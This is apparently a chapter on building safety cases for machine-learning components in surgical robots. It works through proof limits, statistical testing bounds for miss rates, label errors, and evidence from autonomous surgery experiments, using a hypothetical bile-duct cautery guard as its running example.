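Even a tool that could settle any property of any network within a second would not make proof sufficient, because the duct guard's manufacturer has no formal statement of "mark the bile duct" to give it. A proof can show that a model satisfies a formal statement, but it is doubtful whether that statement captures what the patient needs.

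Under the safety-case templates by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), a writer who replaces the claim that a system has a desired property with the claim that it meets certain requirements must separately argue that the two are equivalent, by showing that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. This argument is short for the duct guard's controller, but it accounts for nearly all of the difficulty with the network, and a proof that the network meets its requirements does not help to make it.

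This objection is correct, but it applies only to the claim that proof alone makes a learned component safe. One reply is that trying to prove partial properties is still worthwhile because it exposes faults that good average performance hides. In the colonoscopy study, each of the 300 ordinary policies steered upwards into a bright edge for at least one input, and the pancreas network in the previous section violated every physiological property despite its small average error. A failed proof is often more useful than a successful one because the counterexample is a specific input that developers can examine.

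Image generators can be used to state richer properties. One set of problems in the 2025 competition connects a network that generates road scenes to one that estimates the distance to the vehicle in them. The inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that vary the scenery, instead of thousands of pixels, and the property is that the estimate must be close to the intended distance. With a similar generator for gallbladder surgery, the duct's position in each image would be known, so engineers could require the mark to be within 0.7 mm of it in every image the generator can produce. The proof would cover only those images, so it would not cover scarred tissue that looks like a duct if the generator never produced any. The gap would then be between generated images and real operations, where it may be easier to study.

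A formally proved guard avoids the gap when something other than the learned component can detect the hazard. Contact with the wall of a pond and movement outside a volume the surgeon has defined both meet this condition. The bile duct does not meet it while only the camera and network can locate the duct. A second sensor that located the duct independently would improve the duct guard's safety case more than a stronger proof about the network would.

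The remaining reply is to have the specification require a correct mark with a stated probability, such as the 98% in Claim 2.2, rather than in every frame. Formal methods can handle probabilities. Ayub and Hasan (2017) applied probabilistic formal methods to a surgical robot in *Formal Probabilistic Analysis of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, and NNV includes a method that gives probabilistic guarantees for networks too large for its exact analysis. But to prove a probability, engineers have to include in the model how often each kind of input occurs, and they cannot learn from the network's weights how often surgeons will meet a scarred gallbladder. They also still need the panel of surgeons to judge which marks are correct.

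Proof and statistics work best together here. Claim 2.2 requires the network to mark the near side of the duct "accurately enough" but gives no figure. Under the duct guard proof, after allowing for travel, measurement error and heat, any error that places the mark too far from the tip must be less than 0.7 mm. Engineers can count how many recorded approaches stay within that limit throughout. If at least 98% do, and the other assumptions hold, the proof covers the controller's part in all the approaches that stay within the limit.

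## How much testing a statistical safety claim needs

The duct guard's manufacturer can support the 98% in Claim 2.2 by counting misses among recorded approaches. An approach is a miss if the panel of surgeons finds the near edge of the mark 0.7 mm or more too far from the tip at any point. The number of approaches and their source determine what the count establishes.

A network can have a probability of failure even though the same frame always produces the same mark. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the usual reason for software in general. A program is either right or wrong about each input, but the inputs arrive unpredictably, so the errors do too. For the duct guard, the unpredictability comes mostly from which patient is next.

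### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the network misses the duct in a fraction p of approaches. The chance of no miss is 1 − p in one approach and (1 − p)^n in n independent approaches. If p is 2%, the chance of no miss in 149 approaches is 0.98^149, or 4.9%. A network with a miss rate of 2% or more would therefore pass this test less than one time in 20. When a network does pass, statisticians say that its miss rate is below 2% with 95% confidence.

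In general, the test needs enough approaches that

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p.

The 95% describes the test, not the probability that a network that passes is good enough. If a company made only bad networks, a few would pass by luck, and none of those would be good enough.

| Claim | Failure-free demands needed | Gallbladder operations needed |
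|---|---|---|
| At most 1 cautery injury in 10,000 operations | 29,956 operations | 29,956 |
| The network misses at most 2% of approaches | 149 approaches | About 2,980 |
| The network misses at most 0.4% of approaches | 748 approaches | About 14,960 |
| Injuries in at most 0.15% of operations | 1,996 operations | 1,996 |

The last column uses the assumption that the tip comes close to the duct in 1 operation in 20. The third row gives the limit if surgeons catch only half of the network's misses. The fourth row uses the low end of the range that Cosma and colleagues report for major bile duct injuries, so it shows how much less testing a claim to match ordinary practice would need.

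A hospital that removes 500 gallbladders a year would need 60 years to complete the test in the first row and six to complete the one in the second. The second test can also be run on recordings of operations in which nobody used the guard. To test the injury rate directly, surgeons would have to operate on almost 30,000 patients with a device whose safety was still in question.

The shorter test supports only one of the three factors in the injury calculation. The manufacturer must also show that surgeons overlook at most 1 in 10 of the network's misses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 29 misses, all of them caught by surgeons. A network that misses 2% of approaches produces 29 misses in about 1,450 approaches, or 29,000 operations, which is nearly as many as the direct test requires. Splitting the injury rate into factors therefore saves time only if engineers can collect or provoke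 misses faster than surgery produces them. Combining claims also lowers confidence, since three claims with 95% confidence each guarantee only 85% confidence that all three are true.

### What one miss does

If the network misses the duct once in the 149 approaches, the manufacturer can no longer claim 2%. The bound becomes the value of p at which the chance of one miss or none falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

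With n = 149, p comes out at about 3.1%. To get back to 2%, the test has to be larger.

| Misses in the test | Approaches needed to show 2% | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | About 2,980 |
| 1 | 236 | About 4,720 |
| 2 | 313 | About 6,260 |
| 3 | 386 | About 7,720 |

The manufacturer has to choose a row before the test begins. Suppose it plans for 149 approaches, sees one miss, and extends the test to 236 in the hope of seeing no more. A network with a miss rate of exactly 2% then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 4.9% to 7.5%. Extending the test again after each further miss would raise that probability more.

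The smallest test, 149 approaches without a miss, is also a poor choice for a manufacturer with a fairly good network. A network with a true miss rate of 1%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. At 0.5% it passes 47% of the time, and at 0.1% it passes 86% of the time. A test of 386 approaches that allows three misses would pass the 0.5% network 87% of the time and is just as likely to fail a bad one. Showing that the miss rate is below 2% therefore probably takes closer to 8,000 operations than 3,000, unless the network is far better than it needs to be.

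### Frames, patients and hospitals

The formula assumes that demands are independent. At the duct guard's 25 frames per second, 149 frames take about six seconds of video, so a developer who counted frames could claim to have passed the test on a single patient. But if the network recognises this patient's duct in one frame, it will very likely recognise it in the next, so six seconds of correct frames are much closer to one independent success than to 149.

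Counting approaches from different patients removes most of this problem, but patients at the same hospital still share cameras, surgeons and surgical practices. Suppose one hospital in 20 uses a camera with which the network misses the duct in 40% of approaches, and the network never misses elsewhere. If every hospital performs the same number of operations, the overall miss rate is 2%, so the test should reject this network about 95% of the time. But if all 149 recordings come from five hospitals, there is a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of the five uses that camera, in which case the network passes.

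More recordings from the same five hospitals would not help. By the same formula, with hospitals in place of approaches, the manufacturer needs 59 hospitals to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the camera. A test without misses also does not reveal the problem, because it takes several misses to see that they cluster. The manufacturer could avoid much of this by naming a small number of hospitals in the operating conditions and testing in all of them.

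### The operational profile

In software engineering, an operational profile gives the probability of each kind of input occurring in real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test results predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They add that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

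The network that misses the duct in 20% of approaches with a badly inflamed gallbladder, and never otherwise, shows how much this can matter. Its overall rate depends entirely on how common bad inflammation is:

| Share of approaches with bad inflammation | Overall miss rate | Chance of passing the 149-approach test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50, such as a clinic for planned operations | 0.4% | 55% |
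| 1 in 10, the share assumed in the hazard analysis | 2% | 5% |
| 3 in 10, such as a busy emergency hospital | 6% | 0.01% |

A manufacturer that tested its device at the clinic and sold it to the emergency hospital would probably pass the test, but the device would then miss three times as often as the limit allows. This could happen without cheating, because clinics with planned operations are often the easiest places to collect tidy recordings.

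If the manufacturer knows the profile, it can correct for a mismatch by measuring the miss rate separately for inflamed and ordinary gallbladders and weighting each rate by how often that kind of patient occurs. This also lets it deliberately record additional difficult cases. The method works only for differences that somebody has thought of and recorded, so it would not correct for an unnoticed difference in cameras.

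A separate 2% limit for inflamed gallbladders would protect those patients better, but testing it requires 149 approaches with bad inflammation. If these are 1 in 10 of all approaches, the manufacturer needs recordings from 29,800 operations, again about as many as the direct test. Recruiting hospitals that treat many such patients would reduce the number of operations needed.

### Wrong labels

The test measures disagreement with the panel, and the panel can be wrong. If the network and the surgeons both mistake a strip of fat for the edge of the duct, the test counts that as a success.

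Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, propose adding the share of wrong labels to the failure rate found in testing, a cautious correction that treats every wrong label as if it hid a failure. They prefer this to assuming that wrong labels are spread evenly, because networks often fail on cases that people find hard to label.

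If the panel is wrong in 1% of approaches, testing has to show that the duct guard's network misses at most 1% instead of 2%. That takes 299 approaches without a miss, or about 5,980 operations. If the panel is wrong in 2%, the correction uses up the whole 2% allowance, and no number of recordings can support the claim. Surgeons would have to place the edge of the duct to within 0.7 mm in more than 98% of approaches, which is probably optimistic given how often they disagree about the critical view of safety. The correction is pessimistic, though, because some label errors will make good marks look like misses. Better labels, for example from operations in which surgeons later exposed the duct fully, would probably strengthen this claim more than additional recordings would.

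### Retraining

Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing a fault found in testing can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fix can make the program. Engineers therefore have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure before they can be confident in it. Most models of the time assumed that the fix works.

Retraining a network is a bigger change than most fixes because it can alter every weight, so the manufacturer can't assume that the new network handles even the approaches that the old one handled correctly. The manufacturer can quickly test the new network on the same 149 recordings, but it couldn't repeat a count of injuries in real operations as quickly.

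However, a pass becomes weaker evidence when developers reuse the same recordings. Suppose they try 20 networks, each with a true miss rate of 2%, and keep any that passes. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 64%. Networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same patients, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the 5% for a single network. The problem is worse if developers study the misses and collect training data to match, because the recordings then influence development. A manufacturer that expects to release several versions needs a supply of fresh recordings, or a reserve whose results its developers never see.

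### Why accuracy and overlap do not give a miss rate

Papers on surgical video usually report accuracy or overlap, and neither can replace a count of misses. Pixel accuracy is the weaker substitute, because if the duct fills 2% of the picture, a network that marks nothing still classifies 98% of the pixels correctly.

Overlap, the area shared by the mark and the duct divided by the area they cover together, avoids that particular trap but still ignores which side of the duct an error is on. Take a stretch of duct that is 6 mm wide, with the cautery on its left:

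- One network marks a strip of the right width but 1 mm too far to the right. The shared width is 5 mm and the combined width is 7 mm, so the overlap is 0.71. The near edge is 1 mm too far from the tip, which breaks the 0.7 mm limit.
- Another network gets the near edge exactly right but marks 3 mm of extra tissue on the far side. The overlap is 6/9, or 0.67, and the mark is safe for a cautery on the left.

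The network with the higher score is the dangerous one, and averaging scores across approaches makes this problem worse because it can hide complete misses. A network that reaches an overlap of 0.95 in 141 approaches and marks nothing in the other eight has missed 5.4% of the demands. Its average overlap is still 0.90, well above what most published networks achieve.

It might be possible to convert overlap into distance if somebody showed that every approach above a certain overlap also met the 0.7 mm limit. For the 6 mm duct, a mark shifted sideways by 0.7 mm has an overlap of 0.79, so the threshold would have to be at least that high in every frame. Measuring the distance directly is simpler, and a manufacturer can do it with the same outlines it needs to calculate overlap.

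### The limits that Littlewood, Strigini, Butler and Finelli found

Two papers from 1993 show how quickly testing becomes impractical as the permitted failure rate falls. Both mainly discuss systems like aircraft controls, which were commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this requirement isn't absurd, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

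Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would occur after 1,141,550 years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Stopping at the first failure would still make the test too short, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

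Engineers hoped to do better with reliability growth models, which use the times between failures during debugging to predict how reliable a program has become. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. It rose because engineers find and remove the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

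Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by extrapolating from six experimental programs. For one of them, a growth model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the one-in-a-billion target and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

The arithmetic behind these results has held up well. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, recommends testing of this kind but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability with it is very difficult. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest".

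The duct guard's requirement, a miss rate of 2% per approach, is also much less strict than one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery as a field where people fail often enough that a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month, with a test that takes a tenth of a second, needs 16 days of testing instead of a million years. The duct guard is similar, since it faces one demand in 20 operations and a computer can replay an approach in seconds. But collecting the approaches and having surgeons judge them is slow, and Butler and Finelli noted that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

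The 1993 limits would apply fully to a robot that operated without a surgeon to catch its mistakes. If the cautery had no surgeon as a backup, the duct guard would need a miss rate of 0.2% to meet the same injury target. A machine that made thousands of dangerous decisions in each operation would need a far lower rate per decision.

### Starting from a prior belief

The zero-failure bound uses only the test result, not anything else the manufacturer knows. Bayesian inference combines the test result with a prior belief, which could come from the development log, the data report or experience with similar networks. But a full prior has to give a probability to every possible miss rate, and few engineers could defend such a prior.

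Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states one belief, for example that there is a probability θ that the miss rate is at most 0.5%. The method then considers every prior that agrees with this statement and uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. After n approaches without a miss, the worst case is a network whose rate is either exactly 0.5% or just above 2%. The probability that the rate is at most 2% is then at least

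θ × 0.995^n / (θ × 0.995^n + (1 − θ) × 0.98^n)

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 0.5% | Miss-free approaches needed to be 95% sure of 2% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 339 |
| 50% | 194 |
| 80% | 103 |
| 90% | 50 |

The method gives the probability that this network meets the limit, which is more useful than a confidence level. But it reduces the testing only for assessors who were already fairly sure that the network meets the limit. An assessor who thought this only 50% likely needs more approaches than the ordinary test requires. A single miss also leaves the claim with no support in the worst case, unless the assessor adds further assumptions, because the stated belief allows the good network's miss rate to be exactly zero.

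Justifying a belief of 90% in the first place is harder. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) consider it quite hard to gather the prior knowledge that Bayesian methods need for learned components. An assessor of conventional software can point to a long record of similar programs from the same team, but a new network for a new operation has no such record, and good results on development data are a poor substitute.

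### A model that adds tests around each example

Dong and colleagues' own method gets more out of each labelled example. It has four steps:

1. Divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is small enough that every input in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from data how often real use falls into each cell.
3. Feed the network random inputs from each cell and count how often it is wrong.
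4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its probability in use, and add up the results.

The failure probability is Σ Op_i × λ_i, where Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i and λ_i is the failure rate in that cell. The correction for inflamed gallbladders is the same sum with two very large cells.

Images have far too many cells for this, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to a few numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and tested only a sample of small neighbourhoods around known images. They compared the results with ordinary test errors.

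| Task | Ordinary test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square, first set | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Points on a square, sparse set | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Points on a square, dense set | 0.79% | 0.52% |
| Handwritten digits | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Small photographs | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, network trained on misleading images | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, training on images altered to mislead the network nearly doubled the test error but cut the method's estimate of failure probability by more than two thirds, because the network became much less sensitive to small changes. A developer who looked only at test error, and not at this estimate, would have chosen the network trained without the altered images. Such training also helped a simulated underwater vehicle. On a real ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, though, it reduced average precision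 from 0.99 to 0.80, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

The low estimates are more worrying. If the test points are typical of use, as the method assumes for its data, the ordinary error is already a fair estimate of the failure probability, so it is hard to see why the true figure for the sparse set should be a tenth of that. The estimates are probably low partly because most cells contain no labelled example, and the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct there, so consistent mistakes count as correct answers. For the digits, the sample was as large as the whole dataset, which includes 60,000 images the network was trained on. The upper confidence limits for the sets of points also appear too low. The variance that Dong and colleagues report for the first set implies a limit of about 0.88%, but they give 0.49%.

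They are open about most of the assumptions and describe their solutions as practical compromises. They also tried the method on CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. That is encouraging for small models, but the duct guard's network is much closer to the photographs. For the duct guard, the method would be most useful for finding out how sensitive the marks are to slight changes in a frame. Using its estimate in place of the 149 approaches would be unwise.

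### Credit for failures that the system detects

A network can also output an estimate of its own uncertainty, which the system can act on. Kläs and colleagues show how to include this estimate in the calculation, along with the chance that somebody uses the system outside its intended conditions. In their example, a car has to recognise German stop signs, and they want 99.99% confidence that it misses at most 0.2% of them without a warning. With 100,000 test images, that allows fewer than 149 such misses.

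They then add one consideration at a time. The figures below are the highest upper bound on the failure rate that testing may produce.

| What the calculation includes | With perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Use outside the intended conditions 0.05% of the time, counted as certain failure | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
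| Satellite positioning that detects most driving outside Germany | 0.25% | 0.15% |

With testing alone, even one wrong label per thousand cuts the permitted number of misses from under 149 to under 64. The monitor partly offsets the other corrections. The assumption that it catches 30% of failures is cautious, because 30% is the lower limit at the chosen confidence. In the example it caught 85 of about 200 failures, or more than 40%.

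Kläs and colleagues do not count more advanced software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs towards the safety claim, because its developers have no representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. Without one, they can't measure what share of those inputs the software would detect. Kläs and colleagues still recommend the software as a last line of defence. Their numbers are illustrative, and they had not yet applied the method to real systems.

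In the duct guard, the controller could cut the power whenever the network was unsure. If this caught 30% of the misses, the network could miss up to 2.9% of approaches and the guard would still meet its 2% limit. But the manufacturer needs misses to measure that 30%, and a good network produces few. A simpler method would be to test the network and the uncertainty check together, and count as failures only the approaches in which the cautery stayed live. The same 149 approaches would then cover both. The uncertainty check would cause more false power cuts, which have their own limit.

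### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a range that should contain the right one. With medical images, this usually means giving a short list of diagnoses instead of one, or drawing a wider outline. The method is appealing partly because its guarantee holds for any network, however badly it performs.

For the duct guard, the manufacturer could take 49 recorded approaches and measure how far it would have to widen the mark in each one to cover the near edge of the duct throughout. It would then widen every future mark by the largest of the 49 distances. If the next approach comes from the same source as the others, all 50 are equally likely to need the most widening. The new one therefore has a 1 in 50 chance of needing the most, and the widened mark covers the duct with a probability of at least 98%. With 499 approaches, the manufacturer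 could use the tenth-largest distance, so that a single unusual recording would not set the width.

The guarantee from 49 approaches is weaker than the one from 149. The 98% is an average over all the sets of 49 approaches that the manufacturer might have collected. The set it has may be an easy one, so the chance that the true miss rate is above 2% is as high as 0.98^49, or 37%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the manufacturer needs 149 approaches, by the same formula as before.

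The guarantee also covers only what the distances measure. If it covers 98% of the duct's pixels, the missing 2% could be the ones beside the cautery. The distances are based on the panel's opinion of where the duct is, and the guarantee is an average over patients, so the 2% of failures could all occur in people with inflamed gallbladders. The guarantee no longer holds if the hospitals, the cameras or the network change. Widening the mark also can't help where the network marks nothing. If that happens in even one of the 49 approaches, the largest distance is infinite, and the guarantee can be met only by leaving the cautery off.

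## What experiments with robots, simulators and surgeons show

Experiments are needed to test the parts of the duct guard's argument that depend on how a device affects an operation, above all the claim that surgeons stop in time in 9 out of 10 of the guard's misses. Cutting the power changes what the surgeon does next, and moving an instrument changes what the camera sees next. Running a network on a recorded operation shows what it would have marked, but not these effects.

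The real experiments closest to the duct guard involve research robots whose learned components move the instruments. These robots do far more than the guard, but they have the same problems with tissue, cameras and supervising surgeons.

### Eight gallbladders without a failure

SRT-H uses a da Vinci robot to perform one part of a gallbladder removal, clipping the cystic duct and the artery beside it and then cutting both. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) trained it by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. The recordings totalled about 17 hours and covered 34 pig gallbladders outside the body, according to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the study.

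The system has two networks. Every three seconds, a planner takes the five latest camera frames and outputs an instruction in plain English, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. If the planner flags an error, it outputs a correction instead, such as to move the right arm to the right. The other network turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, and it completed all 17 steps on each. They describe this as fully autonomous, although people loaded the clips and changed the tools, which is normally a nurse's job.

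Eight gallbladder procedures in a row without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 31%. Counting the 136 steps instead of the eight gallbladders adds no precision about the whole procedure. It puts the failure rate per step below 2.2%, but a robot that failed at 2.2% of steps would fail somewhere in a 17-step procedure 31% of the time. *SRT-H* (2025), the developers' project page, says that the probability of failure grows with the length of the procedure.

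The robot also made mistakes in these eight procedures. ZME Science reports that it corrected itself about six times per gallbladder, and in one video the clip applier reaches for both tubes before the planner redirects it to one. When the planner had to choose among 18 kinds of correction, it chose correctly 70% of the time. Such corrections are valuable, but they can't reverse some mistakes, such as a cut through the wrong duct. A safety case would therefore need to count how often the robot came close to an irreversible mistake, which a tally of completed procedures leaves out.

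Kim and colleagues also compared the robot with an expert surgeon. The robot moved less and more smoothly but took about 41% longer. Here they altered the instruments to go through the motions without clipping or cutting, so that the surgeon and the robot could work on the same organs. The comparison therefore covers movement but not the state of the tissue afterwards.

### From STAR to live rabbits

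An older robot, STAR (Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot), sewed pieces of bowel together. In 2016 bench tests on pig bowel, its stitches were about as precise and leakproof as those of expert surgeons, according to Ahmed and colleagues. By 2022 it had done the same task in living animals. Its engineers wrote the planning software by hand, and an endoscope tracked near-infrared markers on the tissue.

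STAR's design has a clear advantage for a safety case, because the markers give the position of the tissue without relying on a learned component, but somebody has to put the markers in the right place. This is reasonable for bowel that the surgeon is holding. It would not help the duct guard much, since a surgeon who could reliably mark the bile duct would already know where it was.

In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues reported in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* a learned policy that used a working cautery to remove the appendix from living rabbits. To their knowledge, it was the first learned policy to fire a cautery in a living animal. They trained the policy on 849 demonstrations from four rabbits, recorded by sensors on a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, and tested it on four other rabbits.

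In each rabbit, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position, handed control to the policy, and then pressed a key to indicate the phase of the operation. The surgeon could also take back control at any moment. The policy completed three of the four operations, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a conventional program that monitors the robot's joints stopped the arm before the policy had moved it, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

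How to count the fourth rabbit depends on the claim:

- **The system completes the operation.** This is one failure in four, so the true failure rate could be as high as 75%.
- **The policy completes the operation once it has control.** This is no failure in three, and the limit is 63%.
- **The animal survives the week.** This is no failure in four, and the limit is 53%.

The third claim is the closest to a claim about safety, and the stopped arm supports it because the robot failed by doing nothing. But a 53% bound has no practical use, and the surgeon's presence contributed to the result.

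Yee and colleagues also report that the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed in all 108 measurements taken while the policy was firing the cautery. The cautery could fire only if five conditions held, including closed jaws, so the measurements would have been the same even if the policy had repeatedly tried to fire it with the jaws open. They are decent evidence that the conventional check works, but judging the policy would require knowing how many of its firing commands were blocked by the check.

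In two of the three completed operations, two of the six measurements of starting position were outside the range in the demonstrations. The policy still completed both operations, and the range may have been too narrow. But a safety case that gave this range as an operating condition would not have covered either operation.

Other recent results are much weaker than eight out of eight. In *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions and used them to train GR00T-H, a general model for medical robots. On a suturing benchmark, it finished the whole task in 25% of trials, and the other models they tested never finished it. On excised tissue, it succeeded at an average of 64% of the steps in a 29-step suturing sequence. If the steps were independent and nobody helped after a failure, it would finish the sequence at most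 about once in 400,000 attempts. Nelson and colleagues call current models fragile.

When Yee and colleagues tested 24 versions of GR00T-H on their own task in a simulator, none closed the robot's jaws on tissue. Much of the other evidence comes from one group, with Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins an author on the STAR, SRT-H and Open-H papers. Results from another laboratory are a better test of how well a method generalizes.

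### What excised tissue leaves out

An organ on a bench is easier to see than one in a patient, and it doesn't bleed or move with breathing. The Johns Hopkins team also added small cameras to SRT-H's instruments to improve its depth perception (*ImitateCholec* describes the equipment). According to ZME Science, these cameras are too bulky to fit through the ports for keyhole surgery, so the robot could not yet get the same images inside a patient.

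The SRT-H developers tried red dye as a substitute for blood and report that the robot still performed well, although it had not trained on such images. This is encouraging, but dye only changes the colour of the scene. Real bleeding also hides the tissue, continues until somebody stops it, and forces the surgeon to change the order of the steps.

Breathing affects the duct guard's proof as well as its network. The proof's limit of 20 mm per second applies to the tip's speed relative to the tissue. If engineers measured that speed on a still organ and breathing adds, say, 5 mm per second, the tip travels another 0.45 mm in the 90 ms before the power goes off. This would reduce the margin left for errors in the mark from 0.7 mm to 0.25 mm.

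Small samples often miss rare anatomy. If 1 gallbladder in 50 has a particular variant, a sample of eight has an 85% chance of containing none. Researchers can compensate by creating difficult cases on purpose. For example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, tested policies on pig gallbladders in which the cystic duct and artery had swapped sides or were only partly exposed.

Their study also shows why performance on an artificial model poorly predicts performance on real tissue. The robot's two tasks were picking up a needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery. The team ran each policy 20 times in each setting and counted a trial as a failure if the robot took more than 40 seconds or if people had to stop it because it seemed about to damage tissue. They warn that a policy trained only on an artificial model may work well on that model but fail when the background or the tissue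 looks different.

Chen and colleagues then added surgical videos to the training data, along with estimates of how the instruments had moved. The table gives the average change in success rate compared with policies trained only on artificial models.

| Task | Setting | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Needle | Practice pad | −1.7 |
| Needle | Pig liver and gallbladder | +29.2 |
| Needle | Chicken breast with fake blood | +14.2 |
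| Cutting | Artificial gallbladder | +3.3 |
| Cutting | Pig gallbladder, usual layout | +41.7 |
| Cutting | Pig gallbladder, unusual layout | +23.3 |

A test on the artificial models alone would have shown almost no difference between the two kinds of training. For the needle task, it would have led to the wrong choice, because the policies trained with video did slightly worse on the pad. Doubling the demonstrations on the pad improved performance there slightly but worsened it on tissue.

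When policies trained only on artificial models failed at cutting, they often misjudged depth or targeted the wrong tube, as surgeons do in many bile duct injuries. Video reduced these errors, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that success rates on tissue still need to improve a lot. They used one robot system throughout, so they did not test a change of camera or operating room.

Yee and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that a policy for living tissue must be trained on living tissue, because training a policy on dead rabbits first made no difference to whether it passed their acceptance tests. This shows that the dead-tissue data added little once there were enough live demonstrations. A manufacturer with only bench data would need to know how badly a policy trained only on dead tissue would have done, which this result does not show.

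### What simulators are good for

Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator before they used a real robot. Each design got 16 attempts of 15 seconds. The main safety measure was how often the robot strained against the trocar, the tube through which an instrument enters the body. If the shaft strayed more than 10 mm from its entry point, the attempt ended as a violation. They measured progress by full approaches, in which the robot lifted the appendix, reached the right place and closed its jaws on tissue without a violation.

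The designs differed partly in how they processed images. Some used DINOv3, a large network that other developers had trained on ordinary pictures, and either left it unchanged or retrained some of its layers.

| Design | Error on recorded demonstrations | Attempts with a violation | Full approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older image network (ResNet-18) | 0.145 | 88% | 12% |
| DINOv3, unchanged | 0.152 | 6% | 44% |
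| DINOv3, last layer retrained | 0.148 | 19% | 81% |
| DINOv3, last four layers retrained | 0.142 | 69% | 31% |
| DINOv3, last layer retrained on data with uncorrected sensor delays | 0.138 | 19% | 19% |

The first column of figures in the table measures how far each policy's movements differ from the surgeon's on recordings, so lower is better. The design with uncorrected delays has the lowest error but rarely completed the task, while the design with the fewest violations has the highest error. Recordings can't reproduce how a policy's small errors change what it sees next. A developer who chose by the recorded error alone would have picked a poor and possibly dangerous design.

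The table also shows why a safety measure needs to be paired with a measure of usefulness. The unchanged DINOv3 had few violations partly because it never properly closed the jaws on tissue. Similarly, a duct guard that marked the whole picture as bile duct would never miss the duct, but it would be no use to a surgeon.

A simulator that ranks designs well can still get their violation rates wrong. The chosen design had violations in 3 of 16 simulated attempts but none in 15 sessions on a real robot with a dead rabbit. If each session had carried the simulated risk, the chance of seeing no violations would have been only 4%. The sessions were also longer than the simulated attempts, so the simulator probably overestimated the risk. It used standard values for tissue stiffness, which the team had not fitted to the real specimen. This error was on the safe side, but a simulator could also underestimate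 the risk.

The winning score of 81% also calls for some caution, because it came from 13 of 16 attempts and was the highest of 31 scores. Yee and colleagues give it a statistical range of 57% to 93%, even without correcting for its selection as the highest.

Some newer simulators are learned. The one in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) is a network that generates video of what the camera would show after each movement. The paper compared SRT-H in this simulator and on the real robot, using three gallbladder tasks and nine trials, and found almost identical success rates. But even if the simulator and the robot had agreed on all nine trials, they could still disagree up to 28% of the time. Matching success rates also don't show that the two fail in the same situations. People had to decide whether the policy or the simulator had caused a physically impossible event in the video, and they counted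 it as a failure only if the policy had caused it.

A learned simulator has no full specification either, so a safety case that relied on one would need an argument for the simulator too. For the duct guard, a simulator would be most useful for comparing designs and finding failures, but the 2% limit still has to come from recordings of real patients.

### Blood, smoke and a different camera

The same rabbit study gives the clearest example of how a new camera can affect a network. Yee and colleagues had planned for a network to recognise the phase of the operation from video. With the endoscope used in the live tests, its output matched the surgeon's choice of phase on only 24.6% of the control steps, so the surgeon had to set the phase by hand. On the earlier rig with a dead rabbit, the network had jumped to the final phase after a median of 10.6 seconds.

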